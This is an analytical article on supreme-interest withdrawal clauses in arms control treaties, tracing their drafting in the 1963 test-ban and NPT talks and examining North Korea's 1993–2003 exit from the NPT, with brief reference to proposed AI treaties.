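# Supreme-interest withdrawal clauses and exit from arms control treaties

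## What a supreme-interest clause says and where it came from

A supreme-interest clause lets a party withdraw from a treaty if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. Most major arms control treaties since 1963 contain one. The best known is Article X, paragraph 1, of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, but the clause lets any of those states withdraw on three months' notice.

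Treaties that ban a weapon include a way out because a ban binds only the states that join it. A government that gives up a weapon risks that a rival outside the treaty will build it or a rival inside will cheat, and few governments will accept that risk without a lawful way to respond. An exit clause also gives the remaining parties some warning. Lord Hailsham, who negotiated for Britain when diplomats first wrote the clause, agreed that it was hard to talk about divorce while entering a marriage. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, he then pointed out that without a provision for notice a party might leave suddenly.

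Writers who propose international limits on AI, including a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks), have also adopted this kind of clause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends fixed-term restrictions with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

### The wording of Article X

Article X lets a party leave when, in its own judgment, extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests in jeopardy. The departing state must give all other parties and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events. Diplomats argued over nearly every phrase of the article.

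The words "if it decides" let the state that wants to withdraw judge for itself whether the facts satisfy the condition. Lawyers call such a condition self-judging. No other party has to agree, and the NPT sets up no court or committee to review the state's decision.

The treaty does not define "extraordinary events", and the omission was deliberate. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) relies on the most exhaustive study of the clause, by the Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker, who found that neither Washington nor Moscow thought it "desirable" to settle "the exact boundaries" in advance. The treaty does not define "supreme interests" either, though the examples negotiators gave mostly concern national security.

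The events cited for withdrawal must be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty." The subject of the NPT is the spread of nuclear weapons, so a trade dispute would not qualify. American officials interpreted the required link broadly. Secretary of State Dean Rusk named the dissolution of NATO and the outbreak of wars as events that would qualify. The events must also already "have jeopardized" the state's interests, so on a strict reading a danger that a government merely foresees is not enough.

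The three months are the notice period, which runs from when a state announces its withdrawal to when the withdrawal takes effect. The state remains bound by the whole treaty until then.

### Moscow, July 1963

Most of this wording comes from ten days of talks in Moscow, where the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows most underground tests. Averell Harriman represented the Americans, Hailsham the British and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko the Soviets.

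The Western delegations brought a draft dated 27 August 1962 whose withdrawal article listed the grounds for leaving. In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who had helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, quote two of these grounds. One was another party's failure to fulfil its obligations. The other was a nuclear explosion by a state outside the treaty, in circumstances that might endanger the withdrawing state's security. Nielsen and Simpson mention a further case from the same discussions, explosions that nobody could trace to a particular state. Under the draft, a party that wanted to leave could also ask for a conference of all the parties to "assess the significance of the situation".

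Gromyko at first wanted no such article in the treaty. He did not deny that a state, the Soviet Union included, might one day face a situation that forced it to withdraw, but he saw no reason to dwell on this in print, where it would make a poor impression on the public. He weakened his argument by saying that Moscow would have to examine the situation if France stayed out and kept testing. Harriman had the same worry about China, which had not yet tested a bomb. He told Gromyko that Washington would feel differently about the clause if the Soviets could assure it that China would join within a reasonable time, but Gromyko could not.

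Harriman's other argument concerned the U.S. Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17* reports his warning that day that Senate consent might be impossible without an exit. He called the exit "absolutely essential" and ranked it above the article on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, which the Americans were willing to trade away for it. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18* reports that he added a day later that, without an exit, the Senate would attach its own reservation, which the Soviets would like even less.

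Harriman offered to call the article a "duration clause" to make the idea easier to accept, and he handed over a new text. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, gives the wording, which was still quite specific. A party could reconsider its position if another party broke the treaty or if any other state did what the treaty forbade. It would have to consult the other parties first and give at least 60 days' notice. The notice would count only if it came between 60 and 120 days after the event. Harriman later defended this limit as a way to stop states from citing an explosion in the distant past.

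Gromyko answered on 18 July with a Soviet version that did not mention violators. It based withdrawal on each state's sovereignty and on "extraordinary circumstances", without saying what those circumstances had to concern. Officials in Washington disliked it. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*, records that George Ball, Rusk's deputy, doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty that a party could denounce for reasons unconnected with nuclear tests, because senators would see no commitment in it. Ball also recalled that the Soviet Union had justified its return to testing in 1961 in about the same terms.

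The talks came closest to failing on 19 July. Harriman proposed to replace "extraordinary circumstances", which he said might be almost anything, with a reference to a nuclear explosion in one of the forbidden environments. Gromyko refused. Hailsham asked him whether he would object to any wording tied to a nuclear event, even one that implied no violation, and according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, he replied, "Yes, indeed!" Bunn and Timerbaev write that Gromyko held out because he wanted nothing in the text that China could read as a hint about its own future conduct. Although he objected to mentioning explosions in the text, he told Harriman and Hailsham that everyone would understand the broader language to refer to them.

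The dispute reflected a disagreement about law. Gromyko held that any state could always withdraw for supreme reasons, so a clause added nothing. In his instructions to Harriman, sent in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Rusk distinguished the *power* to withdraw from the *right* to do so, which Gromyko had treated as the same. A state always has the power to abandon a treaty when its supreme interests are at stake, but it has a right to do so only if another party violates the treaty, international law recognizes an exception, or the treaty itself provides for withdrawal. On this view, the Soviet wording was "totally illusory" because a party could cancel on 90 days' notice for any reason, and Rusk told Harriman to hold his position.

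On 20 July Gromyko offered to add that the circumstances must be "related to the contents of the treaty", which Hailsham called a substantial improvement, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*. In Washington the next day, CIA director John McCone told colleagues that a clause tied to the treaty's content was acceptable and that he preferred a shorter notice period, as the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) records. On 22 July Harriman tightened the English text by changing "contents" to "subject matter" and "extraordinary circumstances" to "extraordinary events". The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22* notes that the Russian text stayed the same. The two versions are equally authentic, and the Russian one still has the word that Harriman had found too loose.

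Gromyko got more of what he wanted in the text. The final clause does not mention violations or explosions, sets no time limit for citing an event, and drops the conference to assess the situation. Harriman got a right to withdraw that was linked to the treaty's subject and that he could show to senators. The Senate consented to the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

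The 1963 clause did not oblige a departing state to give reasons. It required only that the state notify the other parties three months in advance, both in the text that Hansard (1963) printed on the day of the initialling and in the official version in the treaty series of Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1964). Bunn and Timerbaev write at one point that the compromise required a statement of reasons, but later that the test ban contained no such requirement. Gromyko had spoken several times of states explaining their motives, but he meant that they would be free to do so.

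### What the NPT added

The NPT introduced the duty to explain a withdrawal. The United States and the Soviet Union, co-chairs of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, submitted identical drafts to it on 24 August 1967. The drafts kept the test-ban formula and added two requirements. A withdrawing state would have to notify the Security Council as well as the other parties, and state in its notice the extraordinary events it relied on. Shaker called the result an "additional brake on hasty withdrawal action" that left the basic right to withdraw intact.

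Brazil objected to involving the Security Council. Its delegate argued that the UN Charter gives the Council functions in keeping the peace but no role in treaty withdrawal, and that some Council members might not even be parties to the NPT. The American delegate replied that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate said that the other parties should hear the reasons from the withdrawing state itself, and that a direct statement would help the Council do its work. This position differed from the one Gromyko had taken in 1963. By 1967 the superpowers shared an interest in keeping other states in the treaty, and making withdrawal slightly harder suited them both.

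Several governments thought the withdrawal clause was too restrictive. Romania moved to delete the statement of events, arguing that only the withdrawing government had the authority to decide its content. Brazil proposed that a state might leave over circumstances that "have arisen or may arise" and that "may affect" its supreme interest, which would have let it withdraw over events that had not yet happened. Nigeria wanted the treaty to name two further grounds, frustration of the treaty's aims and a neighbor's refusal to join where that upset the regional balance of power. Canada answered that the second would delay ratification, because states would wait to see who else joined. In March 1968 Nigeria proposed a much lower threshold, "important international developments" that were "likely to jeopardize" a country's national interests. Burma wanted the nuclear powers' failure to pursue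 disarmament in good faith to count as a reason for leaving.

Egypt, by contrast, said that withdrawal should not be "a matter of absolute discretionary power" and should depend on a breach or non-application of the treaty, or on a third state's supplying nuclear weapons to another. Bunn and Timerbaev present this as support for the joint text. But the session they cite was in March 1966, well over a year before the superpowers tabled that text, which does not contain the limits Egypt described, so the statement is better evidence of what Egypt wanted than of what the final words mean.

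None of these proposals changed the clause. According to Nielsen and Simpson, who draw on earlier work by Bunn and others, Italy and West Germany had the most influence on it. Both could have built nuclear weapons, and both relied on NATO for protection. They feared that the alliance might dissolve, wanted to keep open the possibility of a joint European nuclear force, and resisted forgoing nuclear weapons indefinitely when the nuclear powers were making no matching promise to disarm. The drafters made several concessions to them, including the withdrawal clause and an initial term of 25 years, after which the parties would decide how long the treaty should last. A self-judging clause particularly appealed to Bonn and Rome because it let them take the view that the end of NATO would release them, without writing that into a treaty the Soviet Union was also going to sign.

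The clause's vague wording was useful to almost everyone involved, for different reasons. In 1963 it let negotiators avoid naming China, and in 1968 it let West Germany and Italy keep a reservation without declaring it.

### The clause in nine treaties

Later negotiators copied the formula with few changes. All nine treaties below contain the self-judging phrase and the references to extraordinary events and supreme interests. They differ in how much notice a state must give, and to whom.

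| Treaty and article | Notice period | Who receives the notice | Statement of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963, Art. IV | 3 months | All other parties | Not required |
| NPT, 1968, Art. X | 3 months | All other parties, UN Security Council | Required |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972, Art. XIII | 3 months | All other parties, UN Security Council | Required |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972, Art. XV | 6 months | The other party | Required |
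| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987, Art. XV | 6 months | The other party | Required |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993, Art. XVI | 90 days | All other parties, its Executive Council, the depositary, UN Security Council | Required |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996, Art. IX | 6 months | All other parties, its Executive Council, the depositary, UN Security Council | Required |
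| New START, 2010, Art. XIV | 3 months | The other party | Required |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017, Art. 17 | 12 months, or longer during an armed conflict | The depositary | Required |

The depositary is the government or official that keeps the treaty's original text and receives formal notices. The ABM, INF and New START treaties were agreements between Washington and Moscow, and none of them involves the Security Council. Bunn and Timerbaev emphasize that a state leaving the NPT owes an explanation not only to its treaty partners, as under the ABM Treaty, but also to the Security Council, which is responsible for international peace.

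The notice periods follow no obvious formula. Harriman told Gromyko in 1963 that notice could be longer or shorter if the Soviets wished, and the three-month period then went into the NPT without notable objection. The 2017 treaty is the outlier. It requires twelve months' notice, and a state that is a party to an armed conflict when that period ends stays bound until it no longer is one. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 on the protection of war victims similarly prevent a state from leaving in the middle of a war.

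### The general law of treaties

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules on ending treaties. It formally covers only treaties that states concluded after it entered into force in 1980, and the United States has never ratified it. Governments nonetheless treat much of it as customary law that binds all states, but Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, calls the customary status of its exit rules an open question.

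Under Article 54, a party may withdraw from a treaty as the treaty's own provisions allow, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Helfer concludes from this that a withdrawal that ignores the treaty's conditions has no legal effect, and that a state that stops performing remains a party, possibly one in breach.

Under Article 56, a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give twelve months' notice. The rule is a compromise. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who drafted an earlier version for the UN's International Law Commission, had wanted to list the kinds of treaty that allow exit and the kinds that do not, and he put disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. His report dates from 1963, the year of the Moscow talks. On his view, a test ban without a withdrawal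 clause would have offered no ordinary right to leave, which was roughly Rusk's reading of the law and the opposite of Gromyko's.

A state may also respond to another party's material breach, which Article 60 defines as either a repudiation of the treaty that the law does not allow or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits such a breach, the other may terminate or suspend the treaty. In a multilateral treaty, the remaining parties can terminate only by unanimous agreement. A state acting alone can at most suspend, which means that it stops performing its obligations but formally remains a party. It may suspend them towards the violator if the breach has specially affected it, or towards all parties if the treaty is of a kind in which one party's breach radically changes the position of all the rest. Disarmament treaties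 are the usual example, since a state that disarms while another secretly arms is in a worse position relative to every other party.

Article 62 allows a party to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A party may not rely on a change that its own breach caused. Finke suggests that an AI agreement might meet the test if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. That seems doubtful, because anyone drafting such an agreement would foresee this danger.

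The international lawyer Natalino Ronzitti, whom Nielsen and Simpson cite, says that an express exit clause does not displace these other grounds. A state that catches a treaty partner cheating can therefore choose between suspending performance under Article 60 and leaving under the supreme-interest clause. Using the clause is simpler because the state need not prove a breach, and it releases the state from the treaty entirely.

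Under Article 70, withdrawal releases a state from further performance but does not affect the rights, obligations and legal situations that arose while it was a party, so the state is still responsible for violations it committed before the exit took effect. Helfer thinks this rule and the notice period together discourage states from leaving in order to break a promise the next day or to escape accountability for breaking it earlier. Under Article 68, a state may also revoke its notice at any time before the withdrawal takes effect.

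### Who judges the extraordinary events

Lawyers and governments have disagreed since the 1960s about how much freedom the words "if it decides" give a state to withdraw. One camp holds that the decision belongs to the withdrawing state alone. Gromyko argued this in 1963, and Romania argued it in Geneva. At the 2005 conference to review the NPT, the United States came close to this position when its representative said that the right to withdraw "remains a sovereign right". Bunn and Timerbaev object that this contradicts what American negotiators said when they wrote the clause. Rusk's 1963 cable supports them, since his main point was that a right to leave has conditions.

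The opposing camp accepts that each state makes its own decision but requires it to do so in good faith. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, a note in the Michigan Journal of International Law, quotes Egon Schwelb in support. Schwelb granted that states interpret the clause for themselves, but added that the parties cannot have meant to abandon *pacta sunt servanda*, the principle that states must keep their treaties, in favor of an unfettered right to withdraw. The British treaty lawyer Anthony Aust reached a similar view from the text of the NPT. He wrote that the words "if it decides" give a party discretion, but that the duty to state the events means it must have grounds for its decision.

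In practice, a good-faith requirement would probably rule out less than its defenders hope. Other states could hardly complain that a government had overrated a danger, because the clause leaves that judgment to the government. They could complain that it did not believe its own reasons, or that the events it cited had nothing to do with the treaty's subject. Nielsen and Simpson go further and suggest that the duty to give a statement arguably places a burden of proof on the departing state. The wording offers little support for this. The notice must describe the events that the state "regards as" having jeopardized its interests, so the state has to explain its view but not prove it.

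The negotiating history partly supports the good-faith camp. Washington refused the Soviet wording in 1963 until it contained a link to the treaty's subject, and even Gromyko agreed that everyone knew the clause was about nuclear explosions. That is hard to reconcile with a right to leave for any reason. But the Western draft had also included a conference of parties to assess a withdrawing state's case. The negotiators dropped the conference, the only body that might have applied the standard they kept.

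Bunn and Timerbaev believe that the NPT filled the gap by bringing in the Security Council. In their view, the Council can measure a state's reasons against the treaty's standard and can delay or prevent a withdrawal that it finds might threaten the peace. Nielsen and Simpson think the same provision lets the Council review and judge the grounds but not veto the withdrawal. These readings differ less than they seem to, because any power to stop a state comes from the UN Charter, which lets the Council act against threats to the peace whether or not a treaty mentions the Council. Article X gives the Council a document to discuss and three months to discuss it. To act, the Council needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so the outcome depends at least as much on those five members' interests as on the quality of the reasons.

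Governments have also indicated how broadly they interpret "extraordinary events". In August 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating the comprehensive test ban, President Bill Clinton said he would consider using its exit clause to withdraw and test if his secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify with high confidence that a weapon type critical to the nuclear deterrent was safe and reliable. His statement, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX* reproduces, concerned only the American arsenal and did not depend on any action by another state. The condition was clearly related to the subject of the treaty, and Clinton's good faith is hard to fault, since he announced the condition before the treaty existed. Still, the ageing of a country's own warheads is very different from the breaches and foreign explosions that Harriman had listed in 1963.

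Ahlström argues in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook for 2004, that a legal obligation one party can end at its own discretion offers little of the stability for which states conclude treaties. A state that uses the clause still breaks no promise, because the clause is part of what the parties agreed.

The drafters pictured a state that complied with the treaty but left because other parties had violated it or because a power outside it had armed. Nielsen and Simpson found little sign that anyone considered a state leaving without such an event. The clause also does not bar withdrawal by a party suspected of cheating, as North Korea was when it gave notice under Article X in March 1993.

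## North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1993 to 2003

North Korea (the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) was the first state to announce that it was leaving the NPT. It gave notice in March 1993, suspended the notice a day before it took effect, and declared almost ten years later that its withdrawal was effective immediately. It had joined in December 1985 because the Soviet Union made membership a condition for supplying nuclear power technology, according to its state news agency, KCNA (2003).

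### The missing plutonium

The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to open their nuclear material to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a separate safeguards agreement, which a new party has 18 months to conclude. North Korea missed this deadline, and its agreement did not enter into force until 10 April 1992.

That May, North Korea declared its nuclear material to the agency, including some plutonium. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a state that wants it for a bomb has to separate it chemically from the used fuel. This step, called reprocessing, leaves radioactive waste. North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990, from its small reactor at Yongbyon.

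Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. If both came from a single campaign, both should have matched the declared history of the fuel. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) says that the plutonium matched neither that history nor the waste. The most likely explanation was that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The agency could not tell how much more, and its officials spoke of "grams or kilograms".

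The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wanted samples from two sites at Yongbyon that it believed held nuclear waste. Its officials had briefly visited one of them in September 1992, a building under military control that appeared to have a single storey. Later information indicated another level underground. North Korea refused a second visit because the sites were military and the agency was using intelligence from another country. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, invoked the agency's right to a special inspection, which can reach places that a state has not declared. In remarks that the IAEA has published, Blix said that the agency had never before taken this measure at an undeclared site. The agency's board of governors supported him on 25 February and asked for a report within a month.

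### The first notice

North Korea announced its withdrawal on 12 March 1993 and gave two reasons. One was that the United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a joint military exercise they had cancelled in 1992. Pyongyang called it a rehearsal for nuclear war. The other was the board's resolution, which it blamed on biased officials in the IAEA secretariat who, it said, relied on intelligence fabricated by the United States. The statement invoked North Korea's "supreme interests", as Article X requires. It also said that North Korea's position would not change until the United States stopped its nuclear threats and the secretariat returned to impartiality, so the decision looked open to bargaining from the start.

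Blix replied the same day that the treaty and the safeguards agreement would stay in force for three months and that he still expected North Korea to admit his inspectors. Four days later the minister of atomic energy, Choi Hak Gun, refused. On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. According to a United Nations account, the Council voted thirteen to none on 11 May, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to invite North Korea to meet its obligations.

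American and North Korean diplomats were by then negotiating directly. In a joint statement on 11 June, the United States gave assurances against the threat and use of force, including nuclear weapons, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. The suspension applied only to the withdrawal notice, and the IAEA held that North Korea's obligations under the treaty and the safeguards agreement continued in full.

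Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June 1994, a year after North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and helped to end a different crisis. Bunn and Timerbaev mistakenly connect his trip to the suspension. They write that he telephoned the White House from Pyongyang while President Clinton's advisers were discussing the use of force, and that North Korea then withdrew its notice just before the three months' notice ran out.

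### The Agreed Framework and its collapse

That second crisis grew out of the suspended notice. According to a United Nations document, Choi told the IAEA in September 1993 that while the withdrawal remained suspended, it was "more than enough" for inspectors to service their monitoring equipment. In a later statement that the IAEA reproduced, North Korea said the safeguards agreement had been "as good as suspended" since 12 June 1993, the day its withdrawal would have taken effect. Blix reported in December 1993 that such limited checks no longer gave any meaningful assurance that the declared installations served peaceful purposes.

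In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor so hastily that inspectors could not reconstruct the core's history, which might have settled the question of the missing plutonium. The IAEA's board then suspended most technical aid to North Korea, which left the agency on 13 June, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). Leaving the agency did not release North Korea from the NPT or, in the agency's view, from the safeguards agreement. Bunn and Rhinelander write in *NPT Withdrawal* that the United States was preparing to attack the reactor and the plutonium plant when Carter met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, and reported that Kim was willing to negotiate.

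The talks that followed produced the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring, and eventually to dismantle them. The United States promised to arrange for replacement light-water reactors, and for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first of them was running. North Korea also agreed to remain in the NPT. It did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until shortly before key nuclear components were delivered, so the dispute that had caused the 1993 notice remained unresolved.

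Neither side got what it expected from the Framework. The target date for completing the first reactor was 2003, but builders did not pour its first concrete until August 2002. KCNA later complained of this delay and of irregular oil deliveries. The IAEA held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea without progress on the main issues.

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to its envoy, James Kelly, that they had a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion, which lets a state build a bomb without plutonium. North Korea's state news agency, KCNA, said the Americans had no evidence. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, call the admission "apparent, but now contested".

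The consortium building the reactors stopped oil deliveries from December. On 12 December North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze, and ten days later it began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. They left on the 31st, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. Jonathan Pollack, writing in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, judges that both governments had abandoned their commitments by the end of the year.

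### One day's notice

On 6 January 2003 the IAEA's board called on North Korea to cooperate urgently. Four days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea on Withdraw* (Government of the DPRK, 2003) declares "an automatic and immediate effectuation" of the withdrawal, on the ground that the United States had abandoned its promises of June 1993, and does not mention a notice period. Ambassador Pak Gil Yon told reporters at the United Nations that day that the withdrawal would take effect the next day (UN News, 2003).

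North Korea argued that it had already served nearly all of its notice period. The Los Angeles Times' *North Koreans Withdraw From Nuclear Treaty* reported North Korea's claim that the period had started in 1993. On this view, the notice period had stopped with one day left and resumed when North Korea lifted the suspension of its withdrawal.

Bunn and Timerbaev count 89 days of notice as already served, which assumes a notice period of 90 days. Article X, however, requires three months, and three calendar months from 12 March 1993 end on 12 June. When North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, 91 days had passed and one was left, so its own count is right. A 90-day period would have expired on 10 June, and North Korea would already have left the treaty, with no notice left to suspend.

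The legal premise, that a notice of withdrawal can be suspended, is much weaker than the arithmetic. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but does not mention suspending one. If the joint statement of 1993 amounted to a revocation, North Korea needed a new notice and another three months. North Korea can answer that it spoke of suspension from the start and that others tolerated the arrangement. KCNA quotes an American official, Thomas Hubbard, who in December 1993 expressed "understanding" of the country's "unique status". But Hubbard's statement was not consent, and he could not have consented on behalf of the other parties.

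The argument would also defeat the purpose of the three-month notice, because a state could suspend its withdrawal with one day left and keep a permanent right to leave overnight. North Korea's own conduct also counts against the argument, since in 1994 it had promised to remain a party. Even KCNA was inconsistent on this point, reporting in January 2003 that the withdrawal had been on hold until that month, but also that North Korea "would have returned to the treaty" if the reactors had come on time.

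If one day's notice was not enough, the withdrawal may still have taken effect once three months had passed. In *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, du Preez and Potter (2003) expected it to take effect on 10 April 2003, three months after the announcement. This treats the January statement as a new notice that gave the wrong effective date. Bunn and Timerbaev mention the same view and observe that far more than three months had passed when they wrote.

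However, under Helfer's reading of the Vienna Convention, a withdrawal that ignores the treaty's conditions has no legal effect, and North Korea never said that it was giving a new notice. It also kept inspectors out for the whole period, although it was still bound to admit them. Still, the argument that the passage of time cured the defect seems stronger. North Korea had informed the Security Council and the other parties and had stated its reasons, so only the waiting time was missing, and that passed. Refusing inspections was a breach for which it remained responsible, but Article X does not make compliance during the notice period a condition of withdrawal.

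The IAEA board also treated North Korea as still bound. On 12 February 2003, within the three-month notice period, it reported the country to the Security Council for violating its obligations (Carlson 2003, *The crisis in North Korea*).

### Whether the reasons met the clause

Bunn and Timerbaev find North Korea's reasons inadequate in both years. They argue that Team Spirit was not extraordinary, because the allies had held such exercises many times. They add that the exercise did not involve nuclear weapons and that the United States had removed its own from South Korea in 1991, a removal that North Korea's 1993 statement dismissed as a trick. They also argue that the inspectors' alleged bias was unrelated to the treaty's subject matter.

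The argument about Team Spirit is fairly strong, although Rusk's broad reading in the 1960s, which covered the outbreak of wars, might also have covered a credible fear of nuclear attack. The argument about the inspectors is harder to accept. The NPT relies on inspection to check that states keep their promise, so a dispute over it surely concerns the treaty's subject. The demand was also unusual, as Blix himself said. The stronger objection is that North Korea had brought the demand on itself with a declaration that did not match its plutonium. But Article X, unlike the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances, does not bar a state from relying on events that its own breach has caused.

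The remaining question is whether North Korea acted in good faith. The timing is evidence against it, because North Korea gave notice of withdrawal fifteen days after the IAEA board demanded access to the two sites. Bunn and Timerbaev think it likely that North Korea wanted to pursue nuclear weapons without inspection.

North Korea gave new reasons in its 2003 statement. President George W. Bush had included the country in an "axis of evil", and Pyongyang said that Washington had singled it out for a pre-emptive nuclear attack and had reduced the Agreed Framework to a dead document. Most of the statement consists of such reasons, although Bunn and Rhinelander write that North Korea apparently felt no need to give any this time. As stated, these grounds were better than those of 1993, because a nuclear power's threat against a state that has renounced nuclear weapons is closer to the subject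 of the NPT than a military exercise is.

North Korea could not easily use its reasons from 2002, however, because its 2003 statement relied on the notice it had given in 1993. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that if that notice was still running, it had to rest on its original reasons. Citing new reasons required a new notice, followed by a three-month wait.

North Korea also said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" and would confine itself to peaceful activities "at this stage". The NPT permits peaceful nuclear activities, so a state that wanted only those would have gained little by leaving except freedom from inspection, which is hard to present as a supreme interest.

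In 1967 the drafters hoped that the duty to explain a withdrawal would act as a restraint. Ahlström found none of North Korea's arguments persuasive and concluded that this duty had not moderated the country's conduct.

### Why the Security Council did not act

In the spring of 1993, the Council had North Korea's withdrawal notice, a statement of reasons and a formal report of non-compliance. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, four of the five permanent members and most of the elected ones appeared ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and not make nuclear weapons. China refused, so the Council only called on North Korea to admit inspectors, and it took no further step when North Korea declined. China apparently wanted the United States to negotiate directly with North Korea, but the permanent members discussed the matter in private, so China's motives are partly inferred.

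In 2003 the Council had even less time to act. North Korea's letter arrived on 10 January. UN News reported that the members had not yet discussed it and planned consultations for the following week, when North Korea would, by its own reckoning, already have left the treaty. The IAEA's report in February gave the Council another opportunity, but China and Russia again insisted on negotiations. The Council did not even order North Korea to keep complying while it examined North Korea's reasons for leaving. The possibility of war with Iraq also preoccupied American policy makers. In April China began to host talks with North Korea and the United States, which South Korea, Japan and Russia later joined.

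China had some reason to prefer talks. Direct negotiation had led North Korea to suspend its withdrawal in 1993 and had produced the Agreed Framework, which stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. A Council order might have had no effect or hastened the exit. But the new talks had achieved little by 2005, and in the meantime North Korea operated without inspectors or the freeze.

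Bunn and Rhinelander stress that the Council's legal power to act against threats to the peace continues after the three-month notice period ends. The Council first used that power against North Korea's nuclear programme in October 2006.

### Resolution 1718 and North Korea's disputed status

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons and in goods for its nuclear and missile programmes, and froze the assets of people and entities involved in those programmes. The resolution also demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty, and required it to give up its nuclear weapons and follow the obligations that apply to NPT parties. China had blocked roughly the same order in 1993. Ahlström had written before the test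 that the withdrawal had brought North Korea no negative consequences, and the sanctions were a response to the test more than to the withdrawal.

The sanctions did not stop the programme. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests, the last in September 2017. In 2016 and 2017 the Council widened the sanctions to cover coal, textiles and seafood and capped the country's oil imports. Enforcement has since weakened, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored compliance. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *DPRK Announces NPT Withdrawal* puts the arsenal at 40 to 50 warheads as of November 2021. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, estimated in 2025 that North Korea had assembled about 50 and had enough fissile material for up to 40 more.

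The parties to the NPT have never settled whether North Korea is still one of them. At their meeting in the spring of 2003, the chair avoided a debate by taking custody of the country's nameplate. Official statements since then have been inconsistent. In July 2005 the G8 governments urged North Korea to return to "full compliance with the NPT", which Bunn and Timerbaev read as implying that it was still a member. Two months later, in a joint statement at the six-party talks, North Korea committed itself to returning to the treaty, which implies that it had left. Resolution 1718 demanded both that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal, which suggests that it had not left, and that it return to the treaty, which suggests that it had.

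Governments have reasons to leave North Korea's status unresolved. If they declared that it had left the NPT, they would concede that a state can violate the treaty and then withdraw lawfully. If they insisted that it was still a party, they would have to count an openly nuclear-armed state among those that have promised not to acquire such weapons. The status matters legally because a current party violates the treaty with every warhead it builds, while a former party is answerable under the treaty only for what it did before it left. Resolution 1718 makes this difference matter less because it binds North Korea under the UN Charter whether or not it is still a party to the NPT.

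### What North Korea built before it left

North Korea developed much of its plutonium programme while it was a party to the NPT. The reactor at Yongbyon, under construction since 1979, began operating in 1986, and work on the reprocessing plant started around 1987. The declared reprocessing campaign took place in 1990, two years before North Korea's NPT safeguards agreement entered into force. If the American accusation of 2002 was right, the enrichment programme also began while North Korea was a party. North Korea showed a modern enrichment plant to visiting American scientists in 2010, but that does not establish what it had in 2002.

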